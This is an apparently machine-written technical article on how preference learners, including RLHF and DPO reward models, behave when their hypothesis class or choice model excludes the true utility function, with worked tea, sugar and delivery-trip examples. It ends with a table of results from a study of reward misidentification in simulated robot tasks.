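# Misspecified hypothesis classes in learning human preferences

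## What it means for a preference model to exclude the true utility function

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their behaviour, such as which product they buy, which of two answers they rate higher, or how they push a robot's arm when it goes the wrong way. Developers use it when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to write a scoring formula in terms of a robot's sensors.

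A preference learner searches only a set of candidate utility functions that its designers chose in advance. If the person's true utility function is not in that set, the learner still returns the candidate that best fits the data, and the standard procedure does not detect the problem. Statisticians call a model misspecified when its assumptions exclude the truth, regardless of how much data is available.

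### Two assumptions

A utility function scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. Machine learning researchers usually call this a reward function. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions or responses. A chatbot is a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible response to any prompt.

The hypothesis class is the set of utility functions that the learner can consider. Suppose a café's ordering app scores each drink as w1 × sweetness + w2 × temperature + w3 × price, and learns the three weights from a customer's orders. The class is infinite because the weights can take infinitely many values, but no function in it depends on caffeine. A customer who cares about caffeine therefore has a utility function outside the class. A learning problem is called realizable when the class contains the true function.

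The app's data contain orders, though, not utilities. Inferring utilities from orders requires a choice model, a rule that links a person's utility function to their behaviour. Preference learning therefore assumes both a class of utility functions and a choice model, and either assumption can be false while the other is true. *Mind the Gap* (2026) treats the two as separate mathematical conditions. The error that comes from the model family vanishes if people choose by the assumed rule and the true reward function is in the hypothesis set. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, describe realizability as the key assumption behind the usual ways of training language models on human preferences, and add that it often fails in practice.

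### From scores to choices

The most common choice model is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers option a to option b:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two options' scores, which equals the logarithm of the odds that a person chooses the first over the second. Say a customer's utilities are 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for water. The model predicts that she takes tea over coffee 73% of the time, coffee over water 73% of the time, and tea over water 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how often one beats the other.

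With more than two options the same idea becomes Boltzmann choice (or Boltzmann rationality):

P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / (sum of exp(β × u(c)) over every option c on offer)

β measures how reliably the person picks what she likes best. As β goes from zero to infinity, choice in the model goes from completely random to always optimal (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). For the three drinks, β = 0 gives each a probability of one third. At β = 1, tea gets 67%, coffee 24% and water 9%, and at β = 3, tea gets 95%. With two options and β = 1, the formula is Bradley-Terry again.

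Under this rule, at β = 1, the customer picks tea about 2.7 times as often as coffee, whether or not water is on the menu. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this property, Luce's axiom of choice, as one of the reasons for using the model. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) extends the rule to human behaviour in general, which it treats as a choice from a set of options, including sets that nobody wrote down. For example, a person who shoves a robot's arm is treated as having chosen that shove from all the shoves she could have given. The paper notes that if the designer guesses the unwritten set wrongly, the learner may draw worse conclusions about the reward.

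To fit the model, the learner picks the utility function in its class that makes the recorded choices most probable. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when both assumptions hold and data are unlimited, this recovers the true preference probabilities for the pairs that the data compare. They also show that the Bradley-Terry model can represent exactly those patterns of preference in which the odds for each pair equal a ratio h(a)/h(b), with one positive number h attached to each option. If a crowd takes tea over coffee 73% of the time and coffee over water 73% of the time, the model implies that it takes tea over water 88% of the time, because the odds multiply. If the crowd actually takes tea over water only 70% of the time, no scores can reproduce all three figures, and enlarging the class of utility functions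 will not help, because the error is in the choice model.

### Good predictions, wrong values

Two 2017 blog posts, one by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and a second by Steinhardt and Owain Evans, explain why misspecification matters for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In the first, *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt observes that machine learning is good at predicting things that appear in the data. Utilities don't appear there, because they are latent variables, quantities included in a model to explain what can be observed. Given enough data and some technical conditions, a well-specified model that predicts accurately will also infer the latent values correctly, but a misspecified model may predict accurately and still get them wrong.

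Steinhardt's example is a shopper who likes cold drinks on warm days, in a data set with no record of the weather. The fitted model might attribute the preference to another variable that happened to vary with temperature. It might become less certain about the shopper's utilities generally, or estimate the utilities of different drinks as closer together so that chance can account for the switching. Steinhardt expects a mixture of these in practice. In each case the model can still predict purchases tolerably well, but its "utility" variable misrepresents what the shopper wants.

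Steinhardt and Evans carried the argument over to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. They describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of an important goal on day 100. A model on which she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that has her goal right, but a few details of her plan wrong, can easily score lower, and a learner that cares only about predictive accuracy will then prefer the first. (They also simulate a procrastinator whom a learner takes to be indifferent to her work.)

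They themselves raise the objection that someone studying usually behaves differently from someone amusing herself, so a model with the right goal ought to predict the finer details better. They answer that people have expected this before and been wrong. In language modelling at the time, programs that treated a sentence as a plain chain of words predicted the next word better than programs built on the grammatical trees of linguistics. This analogy comes from another field and does not show how often preference learners go wrong in this way, but it does make it hard to assume that the model with the correct mechanism will predict best.

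### Noise, scarce data and ties

Misspecification is easy to confuse with other reasons for getting a utility function wrong.

Noise is the first of them. The customer who likes tea better than coffee still orders coffee 27% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Such random errors are part of the choice model and average out, but the shape of the noise can be misspecified. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry assumes one particular structure of noise, in which errors become vanishingly rare as the gap between options grows. Christiano and colleagues thought their human raters would sometimes err however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted agreement at 95% even for the most lopsided pair.

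In practice, people more often mistake misspecification for noise than the reverse. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, note that a person may want something outside the robot's hypothesis class while some hypothesis inside it still explains her behaviour fairly well. The behaviour it doesn't explain then looks like small random errors on her part.

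Scarce data is a different problem, which can be solved by collecting more data. If the customer has made ten choices between tea and coffee, there is about a 10% chance that she chose tea no more than five times, in which case the learner will get her preference wrong or fail to detect it. After a thousand choices, the observed share of tea will be within three percentage points of 73% about 95% of the time.

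More data does not fix misspecification. Suppose people like their tea best with two spoonfuls of sugar, but the hypothesis class contains only straight lines, so each extra spoonful must add or subtract the same amount of utility. If all the data come from cups with between zero and two spoonfuls, the best-fitting line slopes upward, and a million more such cups will only make the estimate of the slope more precise. Data from sweeter cups would give a line that slopes downward. Steinhardt uses the example of a line fitted to a quadratic curve, and distinguishes misspecification from overfitting, where a model has too little data and fits the noise in it. Even with unlimited data, the learner in the tea example ends up with a wrong model, the one in its class that best fits the particular cups it was trained on.

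One comment under Steinhardt's post objects that a capable learner would not keep using a line, but would try other curves and switch to a quadratic when it fit better. This seems right for sugar, provided the data include enough cups on both sides of the peak. The objection is weaker for the woman with the boring task, because the wrong account of her values may predict better than a nearly right one, so that a search for better predictions leads away from the truth. Even complex models, as Bobu and colleagues remark, are not guaranteed to cover everything a person might care about.

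Misspecification also differs from non-identifiability, where several utility functions fit the data equally well and no further data of the same kind can decide between them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how far this ambiguity extends for several kinds of data. In the simplest case, adding 10 to the score of every drink leaves every Bradley-Terry prediction unchanged. Doubling all the utilities and halving β likewise has no effect on Boltzmann choice. Skalse and colleagues propose that an ambiguity is tolerable for a given use if every utility function consistent with the data leads to the same result in that use. Both of these ambiguities are therefore tolerable for an app that only has to pick the best drink.

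Some ambiguities can remain even when the preference model includes the true utility function. If a man always takes both milk and sugar in his tea, or neither, his choices don't show which of them he likes, and this matters when only one is available. His true utility function is still among the candidates that fit the data, and one question about milk alone would narrow them down. Under misspecification, the true function was never a candidate, so such a question can only help the learner choose among wrong ones.

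### Four ways to leave the truth out

A preference model can exclude the true utility function because it lacks a feature the person cares about. Bobu and colleagues describe a household robot that carries a cup while its owner keeps pushing the arm down, because she wants cups close to the table. The robot's objective doesn't include distance to the table. Carefully tracking uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct doesn't help the robot, because all of its hypotheses omit this distance.

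A model can include all the relevant features and still have the wrong functional form. Suppose a shop values a basket by adding up scores for the items in it. Even if it counts left and right shoes separately, it will value a single left shoe at half a pair. Using a straight line for sugar is the same mistake. An extreme case is circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No function that gives each option a single score can reproduce these, whatever its shape.

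A preference model can also exclude the true utility function by using one function for people whose preferences differ. Suppose half the diners in a canteen score hot curry 3 and mild curry 0, and the other half do the reverse. Each diner orders her favourite about 95% of the time, but the pooled orders split evenly, so a single Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly by giving both curries the same score. The equal scores imply that every diner is indifferent between the curries, when each has a strong preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of training methods for language models, lists differences between annotators among the standard violations of the Bradley-Terry assumption.

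Finally, the class of utility functions may contain the true one while the choice model is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a man who walks to a café that turns out to be closed. A learner that assumes he knew the opening hours must conclude that he wanted something else, perhaps the walk. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate regard all models currently used in their field as misspecified in this way, because the true relation between human preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of them. That seems hard to dispute, so what matters in a given case is how large the error is and how it affects the decisions that follow.

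### RLHF and DPO

Two training methods account for most of the recent work on these questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to human comparisons and then trains a policy against it. In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots or Atari games and said which they preferred. One neural network learned scores from these answers by the Bradley-Terry rule while another learned to behave in ways that scored well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the version for language models. Developers begin by fine-tuning a model on good examples, and the result serves as the reference policy. They sample pairs of its answers, ask people which answer is better, and fit a reward model r to the replies. Reinforcement learning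 then adjusts the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of r(prompt, response) − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

KL divergence measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another, so the second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy. This β sets the size of the penalty and is not the β of Boltzmann choice. The penalty is included because the reward model's scores are less reliable for answers unlike the reference policy's, which are the only kind people compared. RLHF has two classes that can be too small, the reward functions that one network can represent and the policies that the other can. Shi and colleagues cite a well-known case with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and a policy of 175 billion.

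Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, fits the policy to the comparisons directly and has no separate reward model. It relies on a piece of algebra. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises the quantity above gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Turned around, this equation expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

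r(prompt, response) = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels, leaving a prediction of human choices written entirely in terms of the policy's probabilities. DPO adjusts those probabilities to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The first term on the right is the implicit reward. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, their implicit rewards differ by about 0.14, and the model predicts that people prefer the first answer 53% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable policy can encode any reward function, up to the harmless term that depends only on the prompt. Their proof places no limit on the policy, but a real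 network can represent only some policies, and these determine DPO's hypothesis class. DPO therefore needs a network that can represent the optimal policy, whereas RLHF needs a reward model that can represent the true reward function.

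## Which wrong answer the learner settles on

RLHF and DPO both use maximum likelihood, which fits a model by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. The classical theory of this method assumes that some member of the model family generated the data. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) asked whether, without that assumption, the estimate still converges as data accumulate and whether its limit has any meaning.

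Under fairly general conditions, the learner converges to the best-fitting wrong model, which is the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the data. Statisticians call this model's parameter pseudo-true. White traces the question of convergence to earlier work by Huber on maximum likelihood and, independently, by Berk on Bayesian inference.

### Why the fit minimises KL divergence

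Suppose each comparison arises in two steps. Some process picks a pair of options, and then a person chooses one of them. Write P* for the true probability of the person's choice given the pair, and P_w for its probability under a model with parameter w. The learner picks the w with the highest average of log P_w over the recorded choices. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches its expected value as the data grow, and the expected value splits in two:

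expected log P_w = expected log P* − expected log(P* / P_w)

The first term on the right does not contain w, so no choice of w affects it. The second is the KL divergence. In the limit, then, the w that makes the choices most probable is the w with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. For paired comparisons the divergence is a weighted sum:

KL(w) = sum over pairs of (that pair's share of the data) × (KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities for that pair)

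If the class contains the true utility function and the choice model is right, some w makes every term zero, whatever the shares. If no w can do that, the learner must accept errors on some pairs to reduce them on others, and each pair's error is weighted by its share. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO minimises the same weighted sum over the implicit rewards its network can encode.

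The derivation skips one technical step, which is to show that the curve's peak approaches the limiting curve's peak. Convergence at every point doesn't guarantee this in general, but it does for the Bradley-Terry model when utilities are linear in the weights and the data are varied enough to determine those weights, because the log-likelihood is then concave and has a single peak.

### One spoonful of sugar

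In another tea example, people like one spoonful of sugar best. Their true utilities for zero, one and two spoonfuls are 0, 2 and 1. They choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, so the choice model is correct. But the learner allows only utilities of the form u = w × spoonfuls.

The data compare adjacent levels only. A share p of the comparisons are between zero and one spoonful, and the rest are between one and two. Write σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the Bradley-Terry probability for a difference in scores of x. People take one spoonful over none with probability σ(2) = 0.881, and two over one with probability σ(−1) = 0.269. The learner's model gives the sweeter cup the same probability, σ(w), in both cases, because each pair differs by one spoonful. Setting the slope of the expected log-likelihood to zero shows that the best w makes this single probability equal to the overall rate at which people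 take the sweeter cup:

σ(w) = 0.881p + 0.269(1 − p)

| Share p of zero-or-one comparisons | Fitted w | Predicted rate of choosing the sweeter cup | Level the learner recommends | True utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.51 | 82% | two spoonfuls | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 57% | two spoonfuls | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.71 | 33% | none | 2 |

The sign of w changes where the right-hand side equals one half, near p = 0.38. The learner infers that people like sugar when p is above that point and that they dislike it when p is below. It never recommends one spoonful, because a straight line is highest at one of its ends. The people and their tastes are the same in every row, and only the questions differ.

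The best-fitting model can still fit poorly. At p = 0.5, the fitted model predicts 57% for both pairs, but the real figures are 88% and 27%. Its KL divergence is 0.208 per comparison, against 0.219 for a model that assigns 50% to every comparison. So the best model in this class predicts only slightly better than one with no information about anyone's taste, yet it gives a definite recommendation.

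### Dependence on the mix of comparisons

Adding a squared term to the learner's formula fixes the problem. The function u = 3.5 × spoonfuls − 1.5 × spoonfuls² passes through all three true utilities, and the learner finds it with enough data at any p strictly between 0 and 1. Changing p then affects only how quickly the estimate becomes precise.

Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations II*, turn this contrast into a definition. They treat a fitted parameter as a summary of the data, whether or not the model is true, and call it well-specified if its value does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. By this definition, the two weights of the quadratic are well-specified and the single slope is not. They expect that parameters fitted to real data will usually fail this test.

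Its companion, *Models as Approximations I* (2014), describes two practical consequences. Two studies can use the same variables and the same model and still estimate different parameters, because their inputs cover different regions. Their results look contradictory even though each correctly describes the same curve over its own region. A model also looks better specified over a narrow range, since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough interval. In an extreme version of the sugar example, where every comparison is between zero and one spoonful, the learner finds w = 2 and predicts every choice probability exactly. No check on those data could reveal a fault, yet the learner still recommends two spoonfuls.

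The same dependence appears when the learner can give each option any score and only the choice model is wrong. Suppose a crowd prefers tea to cocoa 55% of the time, cocoa to water 55% of the time, and coffee to water 90% of the time, and that these are the only pairs in the data. Bradley-Terry scores can match all three figures. With water at 0, cocoa gets 0.2, tea 0.4 and coffee 2.2, so the model predicts that coffee beats tea 86% of the time. But the same figures are also consistent with a crowd that prefers tea to coffee 55% of the time, tea to water 90% of the time, and coffee to cocoa 55% of the time. That crowd ranks the drinks tea, coffee, cocoa, water, so the model would put coffee and tea in the wrong order despite fitting every pair in the data.

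Comparing all six pairs equally often would restore the right order. More generally, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that, in the limit of unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by average win rate when every pair is equally likely to be compared. This is the true ranking whenever a better option does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent. If some pairs are compared more often than others, the fitted ranking can be wrong even with unlimited data.

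Tang and colleagues also tested whether the Bradley-Terry model holds in eight real data sets, including chess, tennis, Go and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models. They rejected it in all eight, but the error can still be small. In Chatbot Arena, with about 1.5 million votes on 129 language models, a system with one rating per language model predicted the next vote about as well as systems that could represent circular preferences. With this many votes, a statistical test can detect departures from Bradley-Terry that are too small to matter for prediction.

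The choice of pairs matters much less when the Bradley-Terry model does hold. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that maximum likelihood then recovers the true scores under a wide range of comparison designs. A poorly connected set of pairs makes the estimates less precise but does not change the values they converge to.

Developers seldom choose the answers for RLHF comparisons evenly, and many may be near-copies. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) studied how such copies affect the reward model when annotators disagree in ways that no single Bradley-Terry model can fit. The standard fit ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others in the data, so adding copies of one answer gives more weight to how the other answers fare against it. They tested this on the request "Describe Paris", using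 a small OpenAI model to write the answers and to simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model scored answers about romance highest when trained on the original data, but scored answers about art highest after near-duplicates were added.

To remedy this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so that two near-copies share roughly the weight that one would have had. They prove that this keeps the learned rewards stable when near-copies are added, and in the experiment the ranking of topics hardly changed. The experiment used simulated annotators and data built to contain near-copies, and they say they don't know how common the problem is in practice. The weighting also doesn't change the hypothesis class. It makes the mix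 of comparisons deliberate rather than accidental, and somebody still has to define the space of possible answers.

When a learner chooses its own questions, the mix of questions depends on its current estimate. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study agents whose actions generate the data they learn from, and note that the actions sometimes never settle down. This can happen in the tea example if an app recommends the sugar level that its current w ranks highest, then asks customers to compare that level with the adjacent one. While w is positive, the app recommends two spoonfuls and compares two with one. Most people choose one, so w falls. Once w is negative, the app recommends no sugar and compares none with one. Most people again choose one, so w rises. The estimate ends up hovering around zero and the app never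 stops switching, recommending two spoonfuls about 62% of the time and none about 38% of the time, even though the majority chose one spoonful in every comparison.

### Why a Bayesian learner ends up in the same place

A Bayesian learner doesn't commit to a single w. It begins with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before seeing any data, and updates it to a posterior. One might hope that keeping many hypotheses alive would protect it against the errors above. For any two hypotheses, w and v, Bayes' rule gives

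log posterior odds of w over v = log prior odds + sum over the data of log(P_w / P_v)

Each comparison adds KL(v) − KL(w) to the sum on average. The sum therefore grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, while the prior's contribution stays fixed. As a result, the posterior odds in favor of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence grow exponentially. If one hypothesis has a smaller divergence than all the rest, it is the pseudo-true value, and the posterior concentrates on it.

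This argument is nearly a proof when there are finitely many hypotheses, but infinite classes need more care. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, gave conditions under which the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of parameter values. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates around the points of minimum KL divergence in classes that finitely many parameters can't describe. How fast the posterior concentrates depends on the complexity of the class and on how much prior probability lies near those points.

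Berk's set may contain more than one point, and then the posterior need not converge. Suppose the tea learner has only two hypotheses, w = +1 and w = −1, with equal prior probability. Under the first, people take the sweeter cup 73% of the time, and under the second, 27%. Each choice of the sweeter cup raises the log-odds of +1 by exactly 1, and each choice of the less sweet cup lowers them by the same amount. At one value of p, near 0.38, people take the sweeter cup half the time, so the two hypotheses fit equally badly and the log-odds follow a random walk. After 1,000 comparisons, the learner will be more than 99% sure of one hypothesis or the other in about seven runs out of eight. Chance determines which one it favours, and the favoured hypothesis will keep switching if the learner continues to collect data.

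### False certainty

Now let p be 0.5, so each customer is equally likely to see either pair. People take the sweeter cup 57.5% of the time, and the log-odds of +1 grow by about 0.15 per comparison on average. After 1,000 comparisons, the log-odds are about 150, with a standard deviation of about 31. Log-odds of 150 correspond to odds of about 10^65 to one. The learner becomes virtually certain of the false hypothesis that each extra spoonful of sugar adds one unit of utility.

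The winning hypothesis predicts worse than a coin toss. Its KL divergence is 0.265 per comparison, against 0.219 for calling every choice 50-50, because it is confident about both pairs and badly wrong about one. The other hypothesis does worse still, at 0.414, even though it gives exactly the right probability for the choice between one and two spoonfuls. The posterior reflects only the gap of 0.15 between the two hypotheses. If the learner had also considered the coin-toss model, that model would have ended up with a higher posterior than either.

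Posterior probability divides a total of 100% among the hypotheses in the class, so a hypothesis can get nearly all of it merely by being less bad than the others. A narrow posterior means that one hypothesis fits clearly better than its neighbours, but it does not measure how far that hypothesis is from the truth. An assistant that asked questions only when its posterior was wide would not ask these customers anything.

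The same thing happens when the learner can consider every value of w. After 1,000 comparisons at p = 0.5, its posterior is centred near 0.30 with a standard deviation of about 0.064, so it assigns a probability of roughly one in a million to w being negative.

### What the error bars measure

The width of the posterior can misstate the uncertainty even about which wrong model fits best. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem applies when a model with finitely many parameters is correct and suitably smooth. Under these conditions, the posterior from a large data set is approximately a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate, and a range holding 95% of the posterior contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that when the model is wrong, the posterior is still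 approximately normal and centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, but its width no longer matches the real sampling error. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, extends the theorem to misspecified models without the usual smoothness conditions, provided that the log-likelihood is concave, as it is in the sugar example.

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate how an interval can have the wrong width, using a model with the right mean and the wrong variance. To apply this to preferences, suppose a learner estimates the average rating of a drink and assumes that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, when the real figure is 3. After 900 ratings, the learner reports a 95% interval of about 0.065 points either side of its estimate, but the correct margin is 0.196. The reported interval will contain the true average only about 49% of the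 time. If the real standard deviation were half a point, the interval would be twice as wide as necessary and would almost always contain the true average.

The usual repair is a formula that statisticians associate with White and call the sandwich. For one parameter and n independent observations it is

variance of the estimate = J / (n × V²)

V is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum, and J is the variance across observations of the slope of the log-likelihood at that point. In a correct model J equals V, and the formula reduces to the textbook 1/(nV), which is also the variance of the posterior. In the rating example V is 1 and J is 9, so the textbook standard error is too small by a factor of three. White showed that the standard significance tests fail in the same way under misspecification and supplied versions that remain valid.

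The correction is not always large. In the sugar example, with pairs drawn at random, both formulas give 0.064. If the designers had fixed the data at exactly 500 comparisons of each pair, the estimate would vary from sample to sample by only 0.050. The 0.064 is larger because it also includes chance variation in the mix of pairs. Buja and colleagues show that misspecified models in general have this second source of sampling error, and that it disappears when the fitted parameter does not depend on the mix. White's correction therefore gives valid error bars for the pseudo-true weight, 0.30, but does not test whether any weight would describe these people.

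### When Bayesian inference misses the best member

The theorems about concentration hold only under certain conditions. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a simple problem in which the posterior fails to settle on the best member of the class. The learner predicts a number y from inputs x using linear formulas of increasing length, with prior probability spread over the lengths, and assumes that the noise in y is equally large for every x.

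A fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is random and y is pure noise around zero; on tails, both are exactly zero. The best member of the class is the simplest one, which predicts zero everywhere. It has the smallest KL divergence and gives the true average of y for every x, so only its assumption about the noise is wrong. It also starts with substantial prior probability.

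As the sample grew, the posterior moved to longer and longer formulas that predicted badly, even though the exact points lie on the correct line and should make the problem easier. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the exact points, so that the noise was the same for every point, ordinary Bayesian inference did well. In a variant with one long formula of fixed length, the posterior eventually found the best member, but only after far more data than a correct model would need.

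A posterior can prefer formulas that predict worse because a Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average, or mixture, of its hypotheses, and that mixture need not belong to the class. Suppose many wiggly curves all pass close to zero at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere. Their mixture gives confident predictions at zero and vague ones everywhere else, which resembles the real pattern of noise better than any single member of the class can. The mixture therefore scores better than the best member on the probabilities it assigns, even though the individual curves predict y poorly and so does their average. The argument about posterior odds above compared hypotheses only in pairs, so it is incomplete when the class is large enough.

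Their remedy is to give the data less weight. They raise the likelihood to a power η, which they call the learning rate, before combining it with the prior:

posterior ∝ likelihood^η × prior

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. Values in between make it slower to abandon the simple formulas that the prior favours. To choose η, their SafeBayes method tries a series of values. For each one, it goes through the data in order, drawing a single hypothesis at random from the current posterior and scoring it on the next observation. It keeps the η with the lowest expected total loss. Scoring one hypothesis at a time matters because a mixture can predict well even when the hypotheses in it predict badly. When they scored the averaged prediction instead, as a standard Bayesian method would, the procedure chose values of η close to 1 and did not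 improve the predictions. In one run with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose about 0.4 and predicted well.

These experiments use artificial regression data and involve no human choices. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data cause the same problem. The results do not contradict Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorems, which require stronger conditions than would be needed if the model were correct. The 2017 journal version of the paper shows that the standard consistency theorems do not cover this regression model.

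A lower learning rate would help little for the tea learner with two hypotheses. Setting η to 0.1 reduces the log-odds after 1,000 comparisons from 150 to 15, which is still odds of about three million to one in favour of a false hypothesis, and ten times as much data would bring the log-odds back to 150. SafeBayes would not lower η here anyway, because it does so only when the posterior fails to concentrate, and this one concentrates very quickly. Down-weighting the data works in the regression problem because the class contains a member that gets the average of y right, whereas the tea learner has no good hypothesis to find, since no straight line has its maximum at one spoonful of sugar.

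## Missing features and what the learned objective does in their place

The learner in the sugar example had the wrong shape of function, but a learner can also lack a feature altogether. If the missing feature is correlated with features the learner can measure, the learner attributes its effect to them. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that cannot measure its distance from people. When its user pushes the arm away from her body, the robot learns to move closer to the table.

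### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. For a linear fit to scores, its size is easy to derive. Suppose a person's utility is a × x + b × z, and the learner can measure x but not z. Leaving constants aside, z splits into a part that x predicts and a remainder that is uncorrelated with x:

z = slope × x + remainder

The slope comes from a regression of z on x, so it is the average change in z that goes with a one-unit rise in x in the data. Substituting this into the utility function gives (a + b × slope) × x, plus a term that a linear fit on x cannot pick up. With enough data, the learner therefore finds

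learned weight = a + b × slope

This equals the true weight a only if the person doesn't care about z or if z is uncorrelated with x in the data.

Suppose a delivery company asks a manager to score past trips. Her utility is 2 × safety + 1 × speed, with both features scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The company recorded speed but not safety. Couriers mostly saved time by taking risks, so the correlation between the two is −0.8. With unit variances the slope equals the correlation, and the learned weight on speed is

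1 + 2 × (−0.8) = −0.6

The manager likes speed, but the learned objective penalises it. Still, −0.6 is the best weight for predicting her scores on past trips, and it explains 20% of their variance. The true weight of 1 would leave errors with a variance of 4, which is worse than the 1.8 from ignoring speed and predicting the average score every time.

The company now uses the learned objective to choose among possible trips, so it always takes the slowest. The table gives the average true utility of the chosen trip, compared with an average trip, when speed and safety are normally distributed.

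| Trips to choose from | Learned objective, correlation still −0.8 | Learned objective, correlation gone | Best available, correlation gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.34 | −0.56 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0.92 | −1.54 | 3.44 |
| 100 | 1.50 | −2.51 | 5.61 |

While slow trips tend to be safer, the objective does some good. Once that correlation disappears, the company would do better to choose at random, and a wider search makes things worse. The correlation might disappear because the company moves to a city where safety depends mainly on the roads, or because the company acts on the objective. If it orders its couriers to ride slowly, the reckless ones may obey without paying more attention to traffic.

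### Comparisons instead of scores

RLHF and DPO fit a logistic model to comparisons, and a missing feature changes that model's learned weights even when it is uncorrelated with the other features. Suppose the manager compares pairs of trips that differ by one unit of speed. In half of the pairs the faster trip is also one unit safer, and in the other half it is one unit less safe, so speed and safety are uncorrelated. By the Bradley-Terry rule, she picks the faster trip 95% of the time when it is safer and 27% of the time when it is less safe, which averages to 61%. A learner that can't measure safety has to match that 61% with σ(w), so it sets w to 0.45. A linear fit to her scores would have found the true weight, 1.

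The weight on speed shrinks because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends. Differences in safety lower the manager's choice probability from 73% by much more than they raise it, so the average is closer to 50%. The learner therefore underestimates how decisive she is about speed. This is one of the outcomes Steinhardt expected for the shopper whose taste in drinks depended on the weather.

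If the learner also measured comfort and price, and safety was unrelated to these too, all the weights would shrink by roughly the same factor and the ranking of trips would hardly change. The scale still matters in RLHF because of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty's coefficient β by that constant. Halving every weight therefore has the same effect as doubling β, and the policy changes less than the developers intended.

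Correlation also distorts w here. If the faster trip is less safe in 90% of the pairs (again a correlation of −0.8), the manager picks it only 34% of the time, and the learner sets w to −0.68.

### When the feature is there and the data mislead

A learner can make the same kind of mistake even when it has every relevant feature. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied both situations with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Each task's true reward was a known formula. They generated runs from an expert policy, replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones, and used the true reward to label the better run in each pair. They trained a neural network to predict reward from up to 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

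In the main experiments, the network received all the information that the true reward depends on.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate when trained on learned reward | Success rate when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

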